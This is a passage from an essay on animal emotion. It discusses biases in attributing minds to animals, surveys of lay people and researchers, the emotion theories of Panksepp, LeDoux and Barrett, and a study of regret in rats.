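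In one respect, complex emotions are easier to test than consciousness. Branding notes that people who identify markers by what consciousness does can more easily treat a missing marker as evidence of absence, but nobody has established that consciousness does the same thing in every species. We know more about what jealousy does, which is to make an animal act to protect a valued bond from a rival. Suppose a large study with high statistical power found that young baboons paid no attention to their mother grooming a sibling, even when interrupting had no downside for them. That would be good evidence that they weren't jealous. The opposite result would be good evidence of jealousy only if the study had also accounted for habit. Either way, the views of researchers who began with different assumptions about baboons would have to converge. They can't yet expect that from research on what a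 baboon feels.

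## Do human biases discredit either side?

When the evidence doesn't settle whether an animal is jealous or grieving, each side tends to attribute the other's view to bias. Sceptics suspect that believers see human emotions in animals much as people see faces in clouds. Believers suspect that sceptics want humans to be special, or want to eat animals with a clear conscience. Psychologists have found some support for both suspicions.

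### Seeing ourselves in animals

People readily attribute minds to things that aren't human. *Anthropomorphism in Comparative Affective Science*, by Williams, Brosnan and Clay, reviews research suggesting that people do this most when human concepts are fresh in their minds, when they need to deal effectively with something nonhuman, and when they are lonely. Most of this has nothing to do with the animal. For example, an owner's loneliness doesn't make their dog more likely to feel guilty.

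Williams and colleagues distinguish this casual habit from the deliberate use of human comparisons to form hypotheses, which de Waal defended. But scientists can slip from one into the other. Bats have eyes and fly around obstacles, so researchers might naturally have assumed that they steer by sight and failed to discover that they navigate by echoes. Similarly, we might call an animal's emotion jealousy because that is the nearest word we have, even if the emotion has no human equivalent.

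The philosopher Mike Dacey argued in 2017 that anthropomorphism is a cognitive bias and that most discussions underestimate its complexity. On his account, we understand animals through the same unconscious folk psychology we use on each other. It works automatically, so a scientist can't switch it off by deciding to be careful. It is also a heuristic, a mental shortcut that often gives a good answer but fails in particular circumstances. To correct for it, we need experiments that show when it fails.

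Dacey therefore thinks Morgan's Canon is a poor control, because it favours a simpler mental process in every case, whether or not the shortcut has failed. If people read too much into a dog's wide eyes and too little into a fish's rigid face, the Canon would help correct the mistake about the dog but make the mistake about the fish worse.

A defender could reply that the Canon is still a useful counterweight if people mostly err by attributing too much. Dewey, in *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors*, answers that trained researchers may already lean towards attributing too little, and that the Canon may overcorrect even if they don't. But Dewey also points out that a biased rule can make fewer mistakes overall than an unbiased one. Suppose that in 100 cases, one rule wrongly denies an emotion 10 times and never wrongly attributes one, while another wrongly denies 15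 times and wrongly attributes 15 times. The first rule is biased, but it is right 90 times, while the unbiased rule is right only 70 times. So a critic has to show that an opponent makes many mistakes, not just that the mistakes all go in one direction.

Familiarity with animals is hard to classify as a bias. *Animal Images Database*, a set of pictures for research on attitudes to animals, cites evidence that people who live with companion animals credit them with richer mental lives than other people do. A sceptic will attribute this to affection and an owner to years of watching the animal, but the finding fits both explanations.

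### An inflated picture of human thought

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of measuring animals against an exaggerated idea of what people do. As Dewey explains, researchers often insist on the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour but explain similar human behaviour by sophisticated thought, so the animal has to meet a standard that many people would fail.

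For example, a man who snaps at his wife may get a knot in his stomach when she goes quiet, without judging that he has broken a moral rule. If we still call his state guilt, we can't rule out guilt in dogs just because they don't make moral judgements. A dog that looks guilty may still only be afraid of a scolding.

Buckner's remedy is to apply the same standard of explanation to humans and animals, as Hume did, and he calls it Hume's Dictum.

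Anthropofabulation is a more useful charge than anthropodenial because one can test it without guessing at anyone's motives, by checking what people do in the situation where the animal supposedly fell short. But the charge doesn't always apply, because people do sometimes meet the high standard. A woman may spend years regretting that she turned down a job, and imagine in detail the life she would have had. A sceptic who says that only humans have this kind of regret isn't exaggerating what humans do, even if most regrets are much simpler.

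### Eating meat and denying minds

Most people like meat and dislike hurting animals, and they can reduce this conflict by believing that the animals they eat don't have much of a mind. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010), people ate either dried beef or dried nuts and then answered questions about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef also indirectly reduced how much they credited the cow with the mental states needed for suffering.

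*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) followed this up with three studies of Australian students. In one, 63 meat eaters rated 32 animals on ten capacities, such as fear, pain, memory and planning, from 1 (definitely lacks it) to 7 (definitely has it), and rated how willing they would be to eat each animal. They were less willing to eat animals with higher average ratings for mind, with a correlation of −0.42. This alone isn't evidence of bias, since people may avoid eating animals they think have minds.

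In the next study, an experiment, 66 meat eaters read that a cow or a sheep would move to other paddocks and spend its time eating grass, then rated its mind. A few minutes later they read that the other animal would go to an abattoir, be killed and end up in supermarkets. They rated this animal's mind slightly lower, at 4.08 on average compared with 4.30. But the animal bound for slaughter always came second, so the second rating might have been lower anyway.

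The last study's control group helps with this problem. In the study, 120 students rated a cow or a sheep, and later wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. One group expected to taste the meat afterwards and the other expected to taste apples, with both foods on the table while they wrote. The students then rated the animal whose meat they had written about. Average ratings fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat, but barely changed among those expecting apples, from 4.40 to 4.38. Thinking about where meat comes from therefore lowered the ratings only when students expected to eat it.

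Bastian and colleagues think that lowering the ratings relieved the students' discomfort, but the evidence for this is weaker. Students whose ratings fell further reported less negative emotion, with a correlation of only −0.19.

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters and got similar results. The animal bound for slaughter scored 4.66 for mind and the grazing one 4.81. They did not repeat the third study, which used essays and has the best design. Mind and edibility had a correlation of −0.45 across the 32 animals but only −0.06 across participants, so people who credited animals in general with more mind were hardly any less willing to eat them.

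The effect seems real, but a drop of 0.15 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale is too small to turn a believer into a denier. Pride was the only complex emotion on the lists of capacities. The experiments were also about cows and sheep, while much of the dispute about complex emotions concerns apes, monkeys and dogs, which few Western sceptics eat. Wanting to eat beef can't easily explain why someone doubts that baboons are jealous. Scientists who experiment on monkeys might have a similar motive, but that would need a separate study.

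Surveys provide looser support. In *Man's best friends*, a British study of attitudes to using animals, people credited pigs, chickens and fish with less mind than their ratings of related species would predict. The study suggests that mind denial may be responsible. Yet pigeons, which British people seldom eat, also scored lower than parrots, perhaps because people think parrots are clever because they talk.

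Stefan Leach and colleagues studied how people respond to evidence, which is more relevant to the question of who owes proof. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that they ran five experiments with more than 2,000 participants. When the evidence suggested that animals had advanced mental, social or emotional abilities, participants didn't change their beliefs enough. The team concludes that people are "too skeptical of animal minds", given the evidence. This is a more serious charge than having a low opinion of animals, because it concerns a failure to learn. But it depends on how far people should have changed their minds, and someone who distrusts single studies may have good reason to change theirs only a little.

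Jaeger, Leach and Zipple (2025), in *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals*, note that there is no unambiguous benchmark for judging beliefs about animal minds, so they set out to compare 444 ordinary Americans with 100 animal researchers. The comparison can show which group is more sceptical, but it can show which group is mistaken only if the researchers are right.

### What people believe around the world

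Most people think that animals have feelings. In *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17, and 190 adults, in 33 communities. They asked whether animals have thoughts and feelings, and then whether these are like ours. In their statistical model, a child of average age, nearly 11, had a 97% chance of saying that animals have feelings and an 88% chance of saying that they have thoughts. The chance of saying that animals feel as humans do was 65%, but the chance of saying that they think as humans do was only 9%.

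The researchers had expected older children to attribute fewer thoughts to animals than younger ones, but in nearly every community the older children attributed more. This counts against the idea that belief in animal minds is a mistake children grow out of. Almost all adults agreed that animals have thoughts and feelings. They usually said that animal thoughts differ from ours, but disagreed about whether animal feelings do.

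Neldner and colleagues say the belief that human thought is unique may be universal, but that doesn't make it a bias. Humans write books and do algebra, so "different" is a sensible answer to a question about thoughts. The interviewers also asked about "animals" as a single group, and "feelings" could mean anything from hunger to grief. Still, this belief may help explain why complex emotions are so contentious. People who readily accept that animals have feelings may still balk at guilt or regret because these seem to involve thinking as well.

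People's beliefs about animal emotions are also correlated with how they treat animals. *The Link Between Consumer Behaviors And Beliefs About Animal Emotions* (Jern, 2026) summarizes two online surveys of American adults by the psychologist Michael Kisley. People who thought animals more capable of emotion were more likely to avoid animal products and activities that use or exploit animals. Kisley had earlier published a questionnaire for measuring such beliefs, the Beliefs about Animal Emotions Scale.

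The correlation can't show which came first. Believing that pigs have emotions might lead someone to give up bacon, but giving up bacon might also make that belief easier to hold, as the experiments on meat eating would suggest. Or growing up with animals might cause both. Even if we knew that the belief changes behaviour, we wouldn't know whether the belief is true, because false beliefs change behaviour too.

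### What animal researchers believe

Specialists might be less biased. The survey by Zipple and colleagues is the best evidence on what they think, though its sample isn't representative. The team emailed university departments and advertised on Twitter, so people interested in animal emotions were probably more likely to reply. Of the 100 respondents, 45 were graduate students and 20 were postdoctoral researchers, and 69 were based in North or Central America.

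In the survey, 98% of respondents ascribed emotions to most or all non-human primates. The figures were 89% for other mammals, 78% for birds, 72% for octopuses and their relatives, and 53% for fish. Respondents decided for themselves what "emotion" meant. When the survey later asked for a definition, 81 gave one, and 56% of these mentioned subjective experience or something like it. So the 98% includes both people who meant a feeling and people who meant only a bodily state.

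Respondents ranked octopuses far above insects, although only 2% studied octopuses or their relatives. Zipple and colleagues suggest that popular works such as the film *My Octopus Teacher* may have influenced respondents, which would mean that scientists are swayed by such works as other people are.

In the survey, 89% of respondents agreed that anthropodenial is a risk, but only 49% said the same of anthropomorphism. Marcela Benítez, one of the researchers, calls this "a big shift" in Emory University's *A Snapshot of Scientific Thought on Emotions in Animals*. There probably has been a shift since behaviourism, but there is no earlier survey to compare this one with, and the two questions weren't equally demanding. To agree about anthropodenial, respondents only had to accept that *failing to consider* emotions risks ignoring mechanisms that humans and animals share, which is hard to dispute.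 To agree about anthropomorphism, they had to accept that merely *discussing* emotions risks projecting human experience onto animals. A researcher could worry a good deal about careless attributions and still disagree with that.

Zipple and colleagues looked for bias by asking respondents which characteristics had influenced their answers, and which of those characteristics an animal needs in order to have emotions.

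| Characteristic | At least somewhat necessary for emotion | At least somewhat important to the respondent's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 9% | 51% |
| Evolutionary closeness to humans | 19% | 68% |
| Use of language | 15% | 44% |
| Domestication | 6% | 25% |
| Advanced cognitive abilities | 64% | 87% |

Of the respondents, 91% said that facial expressions are not at all necessary for emotion, yet 51% let them shape their answers. Zipple and colleagues treat such answers as logically at odds. But something can be good evidence without being necessary. You can have flu without a fever, and a fever is still a reason to suspect flu. Because of common descent, facial expressions and closeness to humans are both relevant to whether an animal shares our emotions. It would be a mistake to treat the lack of an expressive face as strong evidence against emotion, but the survey doesn't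 show how many respondents did that. Relying on domestication is harder to defend, unless respondents only meant that they know domestic animals better.

### Do scientists assume absence when they are unsure?

Zipple and colleagues infer from their survey that scientists have a "conservative bias", a tendency to assume that animals lack an emotion when unsure. If this bias is real, it would matter because it would mean that scientists habitually put the burden of proof on those who believe animals have the emotion.

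The main evidence is that attributions of emotion fell along with respondents' confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 4.5 for non-human primates, 2.9 for fish and 2.5 for insects. Differences in average confidence statistically accounted for 92% of the variation in average attribution (R² = 0.92).

This figure is less impressive than it looks, because it compares eight averages, one for each group of animals. Researchers have far more evidence about emotions in monkeys than in beetles. If the evidence about monkeys is also positive, people will be more confident about monkeys than about beetles, and more likely to ascribe emotions to them. Average confidence and average ascription would then rise together across the groups even if nobody treated doubt as a reason for denial.

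A better test is to compare confident and unconfident people judging the same animals, and the survey has some figures of this kind. Among respondents who were confident about fish, 81% ascribed emotions to most or all of them, compared with 52% of all respondents. For insects, the figures were 45% and 25%. This supports the claim better than the R² does. But confident respondents may have known more about fish, or been confident because they had already been persuaded.

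Other answers count against the claim. Although confidence about insects was low, 67% of respondents ascribed emotions to at least some insects rather than assuming that none have them. Someone who is unsure and answers "some" falls outside the 25% who said "most" or "all or nearly all", but hasn't denied that insects have emotions. The survey therefore shows that unsure researchers attribute emotions less widely, but it doesn't show that they generally treat doubt as denial.

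Confidence may also distort the public debate in the opposite direction. More confident respondents ascribed emotions to animals more widely and felt more comfortable describing their views at professional meetings. If they also publish more, researchers as a whole will seem more convinced that animals have emotions than they are.

### When a bias should lower trust

A bad motive doesn't make a belief false. Descartes recommended his view of animals partly because it cleared people of guilt for eating them, but his argument from speech would be just as strong or weak if a vegetarian had made it, and anyone can examine it without trusting him.

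Motives matter more when we have to rely on someone's judgement. Suppose a farmer tells us that cows don't grieve for their calves. His word is evidence if he is more likely to say this when it is true than when it is false. Say he would deny grief 80% of the time if cows don't grieve, and 20% of the time if they do. If we started with a 50% probability that cows grieve, his denial should lower it to 20%. But if he has a strong motive, and would deny grief 90% of the time either way, the probability should stay at 50%. We should ignore him, but we shouldn't conclude that cows grieve. The same goes for an owner who would say her dog felt guilty whatever it had done.

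Agreement among many people adds little evidence if they share the same motive. A bias can also affect research without making any single study wrong, by influencing which questions scientists ask and how they describe what they see. Researchers can guard against some of this. For example, they can withhold from the people who score videos of animals which treatment each animal received, and they can state in advance what result would count against their hypothesis.

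These biases don't move the burden of proof to either side. The experiments on meat eating suggest that some people attribute too little to animals, and the research on loneliness suggests that some attribute too much. But nobody knows how large either error is for jealousy or grief, so we can't say whether to adjust our estimates up or down. We can, however, be less confident in estimates that rest on impressions.

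An accusation of bias also needs evidence. Someone who says a particular sceptic denies grief in cows in order to enjoy beef is making a claim about that person, and a 0.15-point shift in the average answers of 959 other people does little to support it.

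## Do theories of emotion give reasons to think complex emotions are uniquely human?

A sceptic who says that only humans feel guilt could try to meet the burden of proof by showing that guilt, by its nature, requires something only human brains have. This would give the sceptic good grounds for the claim without testing every species. Three influential theories of emotion bear on whether this approach can work. When a hiker and a rat both freeze at the sight of a snake, the theories are similar in much of what they say happens in the body, but they differ on where the fear comes from.

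### Panksepp's seven systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that all mammals inherit seven emotional systems, located deep beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) names them SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. The names are capitalized to show that they refer to brain systems, which may not match the everyday words exactly. On his account, the snake activates the FEAR system in both the hiker and the rat, which causes the freezing and also feels bad. The hiker's thoughts about venom only add to a feeling that is already there.

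His main evidence comes from electrical stimulation. A current in one part of an animal's brain makes it behave as if afraid, and a current in another part makes it attack. Animals also care whether the current is on. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes how Panksepp, as a student, used currents to produce two kinds of attack in rats: an angry attack on another rat and a quiet, predatory bite on a mouse. The rats worked to switch off the current that caused the angry attack and to switch on the one that caused the predatory bite. Rats also make short, high-pitched chirps in pleasant situations, and they will stimulate themselves at every site where a current produces these chirps.

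Animals that lose their neocortex early in life still show all the basic emotional behaviours, including play. When surgeons stimulate comparable regions beneath the neocortex in people, the patients report strong emotions that seem to arise for no reason.

This is good evidence that mammals share emotions, but weaker evidence that they share feelings. The human patients had a working cortex, so their reports can't show that feelings arise without one, and the animals without a neocortex couldn't report anything. Panksepp objected that giving the cortex this role adds "an additional loop of complexity". But human brains do contain such a loop, and the dispute is about what it does.

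Panksepp's theory offers little support for the claim that animals feel guilt. He put guilt, shame and jealousy at a "tertiary" level, where thought and social learning combine with raw emotions, and considered such emotions nearly impossible to study in animals. He counted ordinary grief as tertiary too, so an animal with an active PANIC/GRIEF system isn't necessarily grieving as a widow does.

### LeDoux's two pathways

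Joseph LeDoux spent decades studying how rats learn about danger. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone before each shock and soon freezes at the tone alone. LeDoux and others traced this learning to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that popular writers came to call the "fear centre". In his 2011 review, de Waal used the amygdala to argue that people and other animals share fear. People report anxiety when their amygdala is active, and rats freeze or flee when researchers stimulate theirs, so he found it hard to avoid concluding that both are in the same state.

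In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) rejects this inference. He proposes that the sight of the snake sets off two processes. One runs through the amygdala, which makes the hiker freeze and prepares the body for danger. The other runs through the cortex, which combines the sight of the snake with memories, knowledge and signals from the body to produce the conscious experience of being afraid. The freezing and the experience usually occur together, but the experience doesn't cause the freezing. LeDoux therefore calls the amygdala's circuits "defensive survival circuits" and keeps the word "fear" for the experience. So he can accept that the snake puts the rat in a defensive state while doubting that the rat feels afraid.

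LeDoux's evidence comes mostly from people. When researchers flash threatening pictures too briefly for people to notice, the amygdala responds and the body reacts, but people report no fear. Some patients with a damaged amygdala can still have emotional experiences. LeDoux also points out that drug companies expected that drugs that made rodents less timid would also make people less anxious, but many of these drugs failed in human trials.

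These findings show that activity in the amygdala isn't enough for conscious fear. They are weaker evidence against Panksepp's view that emotional feelings mainly arise lower in the brain, in the midbrain's periaqueductal grey. A picture that nobody notices might barely affect that region. The drugs may also have failed for other reasons, such as differences between a timid rat and a person with an anxiety disorder.

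The argument for human uniqueness relies on the psychologist Endel Tulving's distinction between three kinds of consciousness. Anoetic consciousness is a vague awareness at the edge of attention. Noetic consciousness is awareness of facts, such as that a snake is present and that snakes are dangerous. Autonoetic consciousness is awareness of oneself as someone with a past and a future, whom the snake could hurt. According to *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State*, LeDoux proposed in 2021 that all emotional states are autonoetic. LeDoux (2019), in *The Tricky Problem with Other Minds*, reports Tulving's view that only humans have autonoetic consciousness, and suggests that circuits at the very front of the human brain, which no other animal has, may explain why. Together these claims imply that no other animal consciously feels fear, let alone guilt.

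LeDoux himself is more cautious. In 2022 he wrote that he doesn't deny consciousness in other animals, and called his ideas about its evolution "highly speculative". He thinks other primates may have noetic experiences, and that other mammals may have simpler ones. He also objects to the label "anthropodenier", because asking for better evidence isn't denial. His objection is fair, but he does more than ask for evidence when he says that animals without our brain mechanisms are unlikely to have experiences like ours.

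His more recent work leaves more room for animal feelings than the argument from Tulving suggests. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a 2026 review of LeDoux's book of the same name, notes that he doesn't think a mental model of a situation is enough for conscious experience. The review suggests that anoetic consciousness may be part of what else is needed. Birch (2024), in *Emotionless Animals?*, points out that LeDoux and his co-authors allowed in 2023 that probably all mammals have anoetic consciousness. If so, the human additions may change how it feels to face a snake but not be necessary for feeling something.

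### Barrett's constructed emotions

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks the brain makes each instance of fear on the spot. On her theory of constructed emotion, the hiker's brain constantly predicts and interprets signals from the body, such as a racing heart, and from the surroundings. When it applies the concept "fear" to the bodily signals and the snake, the hiker is afraid. If it applied a different concept, a similar racing heart might be part of excitement or anger.

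A concept here is a way of grouping things, and it need not involve a word or deliberate thought. Barrett stresses that instances of an emotion may have little in common physically. In Birch's examples, a frightened person might run from a bear, hesitate before walking onto a comedy stage, or freeze at an email about a job application. In *Do animals have emotions or are we merely projecting our own?*, an essay published in the Irish Examiner, Barrett compares emotions to planets. Mercury is a small, hot rock and Jupiter is a huge ball of gas, but people group them together because both orbit the sun.

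Barrett's supporters point out that people differ in how finely they distinguish their emotions. Some can say only that they feel bad, while those Barrett calls "sommeliers of emotion" can easily tell whether they are anxious, weary or jaded. But someone who agrees with Panksepp can reply that these people are just better at recognizing blends of basic emotions.

Comparing languages doesn't settle the question either. A study of more than 2,000 languages found enough similarity to translate words like "anger" and "fear", but enough variation to suggest that people in different cultures experience these emotions differently. Barrett can explain the similarity by saying that people everywhere face similar dangers and so find similar concepts useful. Her opponents can say the variation arises because cultures blend the basic emotions differently and have different rules about showing them. Birch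 calls the debate a deadlock. Computer modelling has also given mixed results. Axios reports that artificial neural networks built by Gaurav Suri and James Gross behaved in some circumstances as if emotions were innate, and in others as if they were learned.

### No concept, no emotion

Birch reconstructs how Barrett's theory could make emotions uniquely human. The argument has three premises.

1. An animal has an emotion only if it applies a concept of that emotion to its own state.
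2. Emotion concepts are abstract, and group situations partly by social norms about how to respond to them.
3. Only humans can form concepts of this kind.

Barrett's argument implies that only humans have emotions. It doesn't assume that emotions need language, but language helps children learn emotion concepts. Adults call many different situations "fear", much as they call coins, banknotes and numbers on a screen "money". Barrett accepts that chimpanzees can form some abstract categories, but writes that "only we have the wiring to compute abstractions of this magnitude".

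The second premise is more plausible for guilt than for fear. A person may feel guilty about breaking a friend's vase, forgetting a birthday or surviving an accident that killed someone else. These situations look nothing alike, and the thought of having failed someone seems to be what connects them. That connection is hard to describe without mentioning norms.

One could challenge the third premise by pointing out that some animals recognize abstract relations. Bees, for example, can learn to respond to whether two things are the same or different. But Birch points out that this isn't enough, because Barrett's emotion concepts also require a grasp of social norms, which he doubts even great apes have. Andrews is more willing to attribute such a grasp to apes, so the premise is in dispute.

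Barrett responds that an animal's fear can be real for the people watching it without being real for the animal. Birch imagines a mouse that startles in front of a camera. Years later, a scientist watches the recording and decides the mouse was afraid. On Barrett's view, the mouse was then afraid from the scientist's perspective, but it wouldn't have been if nobody had watched. Yet watching the recording changes nothing about what the mouse felt or did. Birch concludes that this saves animal emotions only in a very thin sense. He seems right, because someone who asks whether a dog feels guilty is asking about the dog, not whether people would call it guilty.

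### Are emotions more like smells?

Birch's alternative keeps the idea that concepts shape emotions but drops the claim that the instances of an emotion have nothing physical in common. He compares emotion concepts to concepts of smells, such as vanilla or citrus. A trained perfumer experiences smells differently from a novice, so concepts affect the experience. But things that smell of citrus still affect the nose in similar ways, even though several mixtures of molecules can produce the smell and the similarity is hard to find by studying the molecules.

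Birch suggests that fear may likewise rest on real similarities in the brain, including activity in circuits like those Panksepp described. The pattern of activity might take several forms, which would help explain why brain imaging hasn't found a single signature of fear. Birch calls this the "grounded" version of the theory. An animal could then learn a concept of fear by recognizing a recurring pattern in its own state, without understanding any social norms.

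But Birch warns that other animals may group their states differently from us. A dog may have no concept of vanilla, because vanilla may not matter to dogs. Similarly, it may group its inner states in ways that are useful to dogs but don't match our "fear" or "anger". So the grounded version makes it easier to believe that animals have emotions, but doesn't guarantee that they resemble ours. This is a problem for both the sceptic and de Waal's claim that every human emotion has a parallel in animals.

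The grounded version also helps less with guilt than with fear. Guilt and the fear of being found out may feel much the same in the body, and the difference may lie in how the person understands the situation. If so, an animal couldn't acquire a concept of guilt just by recognizing a pattern in its bodily signals. Birch's theory also allows the outside situation to matter, but it doesn't explain how an animal would come to group situations by whether it had wronged someone.

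In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* (2024), Barrett and Lida classify scents as abstract categories because different chemicals can produce the same smell. This helps Birch, although it looks like an objection to his comparison. If smells are abstract categories, dogs use abstract categories all the time, so emotion concepts can't be beyond dogs just because they are abstract. A sceptic would have to rely on the norms, or argue that emotions require much more abstraction.

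Barrett and Lida also change the theory in a way that makes Birch's position harder to defend. Barrett used to say that the brain makes emotions by categorizing simple feelings, such as unpleasant tension. She and Lida now say that the brain computes pleasantness and unpleasantness themselves as it interprets its signals. Birch holds that animals without emotion concepts could still have raw experiences that feel good or bad, which he thinks would be enough for their interests to matter morally. On the revised theory, such experiences depend on interpretation too. Animals may still have them, and Barrett was fairly confident in 2017 that mammals do, in a passage that Bownds (2020) quotes in *The emotions of animals*.

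Karlijn van Heijst, Mariska Kret and Annemie Ploeger (2025) suggested a compromise in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, in which theories of basic emotions explain states of the body and Barrett's theory explains the feelings that arise from those states. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* that this division misrepresents the theory. So a defender of animal emotions can't set Barrett's theory aside by saying it is only about feelings.

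### Have philosophers made emotions too complicated?

The philosophers Mark Rowlands and Susana Monsó think people often deny abilities to animals because they describe those abilities in needlessly complicated terms. One form of this mistake, they write in *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, is to assume that having a mental state requires thinking about mental states. The philosopher Donald Davidson, for instance, argued that being surprised requires realizing that an earlier belief was false. Rowlands and Monsó reply with the example of Hugo, a dog who finds a large bullfrog on the patio one night and stares at it for about thirty seconds. They argue that Hugo is surprised if something in his mind detects a mismatch between what he expected and what he finds, even if he has no concept of belief.

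The second mistake is to confuse making a judgement with "tracking" it. When a little dog fears a big dog, a philosopher might say that the little dog must judge that the big dog deserves to be feared, and then doubt that dogs can make such judgements. Rowlands and Monsó answer that this judgement must be true for the fear to be well founded, but the little dog need not make it. They say the same of a capuchin monkey that throws away its cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape. If the monkey is indignant, its indignation is appropriate only if someone has wronged it, but it doesn't need a concept of wrongdoing.

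Rowlands and Monsó also criticize theories on which a mental state becomes conscious only when the subject has a higher-order thought about it, a broad family that includes LeDoux's theory. If the higher-order thought is itself conscious, they argue, the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain. If it isn't, they find it mysterious that the thought could make anything else conscious. They dismiss this second option too quickly, because any explanation of consciousness that doesn't assume it has to begin with something that isn't conscious. But LeDoux does need to explain why representing a state again in the prefrontal cortex would make it felt.

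The objection applies less directly to Barrett. On her theory, the hiker doesn't have to judge that she is afraid, because her brain categorizes its signals automatically. The better objection is that Barrett makes the categories too demanding. Birch raises it when he calls it implausible that a mouse's fear could depend on whether mice understand social norms.

Like Buckner's demand for equal standards, Rowlands and Monsó's objection removes a reason to deny guilt to animals but provides no evidence that any animal feels it. In the capuchin example, they assume for the sake of argument that the monkey is indignant, and show only that its indignation wouldn't require moral concepts. The monkey may just be frustrated at getting cucumber, as Wynne's criticism of the experiment suggests.

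### Do the theories meet the burden?

Barrett's theory comes closest to supporting the sceptic's claim that complex emotions are uniquely human, but Birch thinks there isn't yet compelling evidence for it. Even if the theory is true, the sceptic also has to show that no other animal can form the relevant concepts. So for now the sceptic can say only that guilt would be uniquely human if both of these disputed claims were true.

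Barrett's theory still gives some reason to think that guilt is uniquely human. Suppose someone thinks the theory has a 30% chance of being true. They think the chance that only humans feel guilt is 90% if the theory is true and 40% if it is false. Their overall probability that only humans feel guilt should then be 55% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4). The theory has made them more doubtful about guilt in animals, but 55% is far too low to justify asserting that animals don't feel it. Someone who finds Barrett's theory less plausible, or who already doubted that animals feel guilt, would change their mind less.

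Barrett's theory would also rule out more animal emotions than many sceptics want. If having an emotion requires having the concept of it, the argument that rules out guilt in dogs would also rule out fear in mice, so it doesn't support the common view that animals share our basic emotions but not our complex ones. It also seems to imply that a baby has no fear until it acquires the concept.

LeDoux comes closer to identifying a specific difference in the brain. He connects circuits found only in humans with awareness of oneself over time, and this awareness with emotional experience, which is the kind of link a sceptic needs. Researchers could test part of it by studying people with damage to these circuits. If these people still felt guilty in the ordinary way, the circuits would probably not be necessary for guilt. Even if the link held, it might show only that animals lack guilt as we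 experience it, and they might have some other kind of experience. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* explains that, on theories like LeDoux's, shared circuits are not enough for "a subjective emotional experience as humans conceive it".

### Is guilt easier to deny than fear?

The three theories give different answers. Panksepp thought there was strong experimental evidence that mammals share fear, and no comparable evidence about guilt. But he also thought researchers couldn't study guilt properly in animals, so the lack of evidence is a poor reason to conclude that they don't have it. LeDoux thinks conscious fear and conscious guilt both need the cortex. If every emotional experience also needs awareness of oneself over time, that requirement is no reason to attribute fear to animals but not guilt. Barrett doesn't accept a list of basic emotions, and thinks the brain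 constructs fear and guilt in the same general way.

Even people who accept basic emotions have trouble explaining complex ones. The psychologist Andrew Ortony told Axios that nobody can state the rules for getting non-basic emotions out of basic ones. A person can be angry and disgusted at a blocked drain without feeling contempt for it, which counts against one philosopher's proposal that contempt is a blend of anger and disgust. If guilt combines fear or sadness with some understanding of having harmed someone, both sceptics and believers need to say what that understanding involves before they can look for it in animals.

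There is still a good reason to be more doubtful about guilt than about fear. If an emotion requires everything a simpler one does plus something more, an animal is less likely to have the more complex one, or at best equally likely. How much less likely depends on the extra requirement, which differs from one complex emotion to another. Jealousy may require little more than recognizing a rival, and regret may require some memory of a choice and its alternatives. But guilt may require understanding that one has wronged someone, which is harder to find in other animals.

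Researchers can test some of these requirements. LeDoux notes that they have already tested primates, rodents and birds for memories of what happened, where and when. He thinks such experiments reach the "finish line of consciousness" without crossing it, because an animal might use these memories without being aware of itself in the past. That limits what the experiments can show about the feeling of regret. But an animal that remembers an option it passed up, and changes its behaviour because of it, could have regret as an emotion even if nobody can tell whether it feels regret.

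## What have studies of jealousy, guilt, empathy, fairness, regret and grief found?

### Regret in rats

Adam Steiner and David Redish looked for signs that rats remember a missed option and act differently because of it. In *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making on a neuroeconomic task* (2014), they describe four rats that ran laps of a track with four feeding stations, each with a different flavour of food. The rats had an hour to collect food. When a rat reached a station, the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait to be fed, and it could wait or move on. Over many sessions, each rat's choices showed how long it would normally wait for each flavour.

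Steiner and Redish studied cases where a rat skipped a wait it would normally have accepted, then found a much longer one at the next station. They compared these mistakes with bad luck, where the rat met the same long wait after accepting the previous offer or after skipping one that was too long anyway. A person would regret the mistake but only be disappointed by the bad luck.

After a mistake, the rats more often paused and looked back at the station they had left. They were also more likely to put up with the long wait, and they ate faster when the food came. Steiner and Redish also recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. People with damage there seem to feel little regret. When a rat looked back, activity in this region resembled the pattern from entering the missed station more than the pattern from eating the food there. That fits regret, which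 is about one's own action as well as the loss.

The most useful comparison is with rats that had skipped a bad offer, because they were just as unfed as the rats that had made a mistake. But the mistakes resulted from the rats' own choices, so a rat that skipped a good offer may already have been distracted or restless, and may have stayed that way at the next station. Researchers could test this by sometimes closing a gate on a rat that was about to accept a good offer. If regret explains the looking back, rats should look back less when the gate made them miss the offer. The original experiment also didn't show that the missed offer felt bad to the rats. Still, it is the best evidence so far that an animal other than a primate represents its own missed opportunities and adjusts its behaviour to them. In 2018 Redish and two colleagues reported that mice on a similar task gradually learnt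 to avoid the choices that led to such mistakes.

### Guilt and the guilty look

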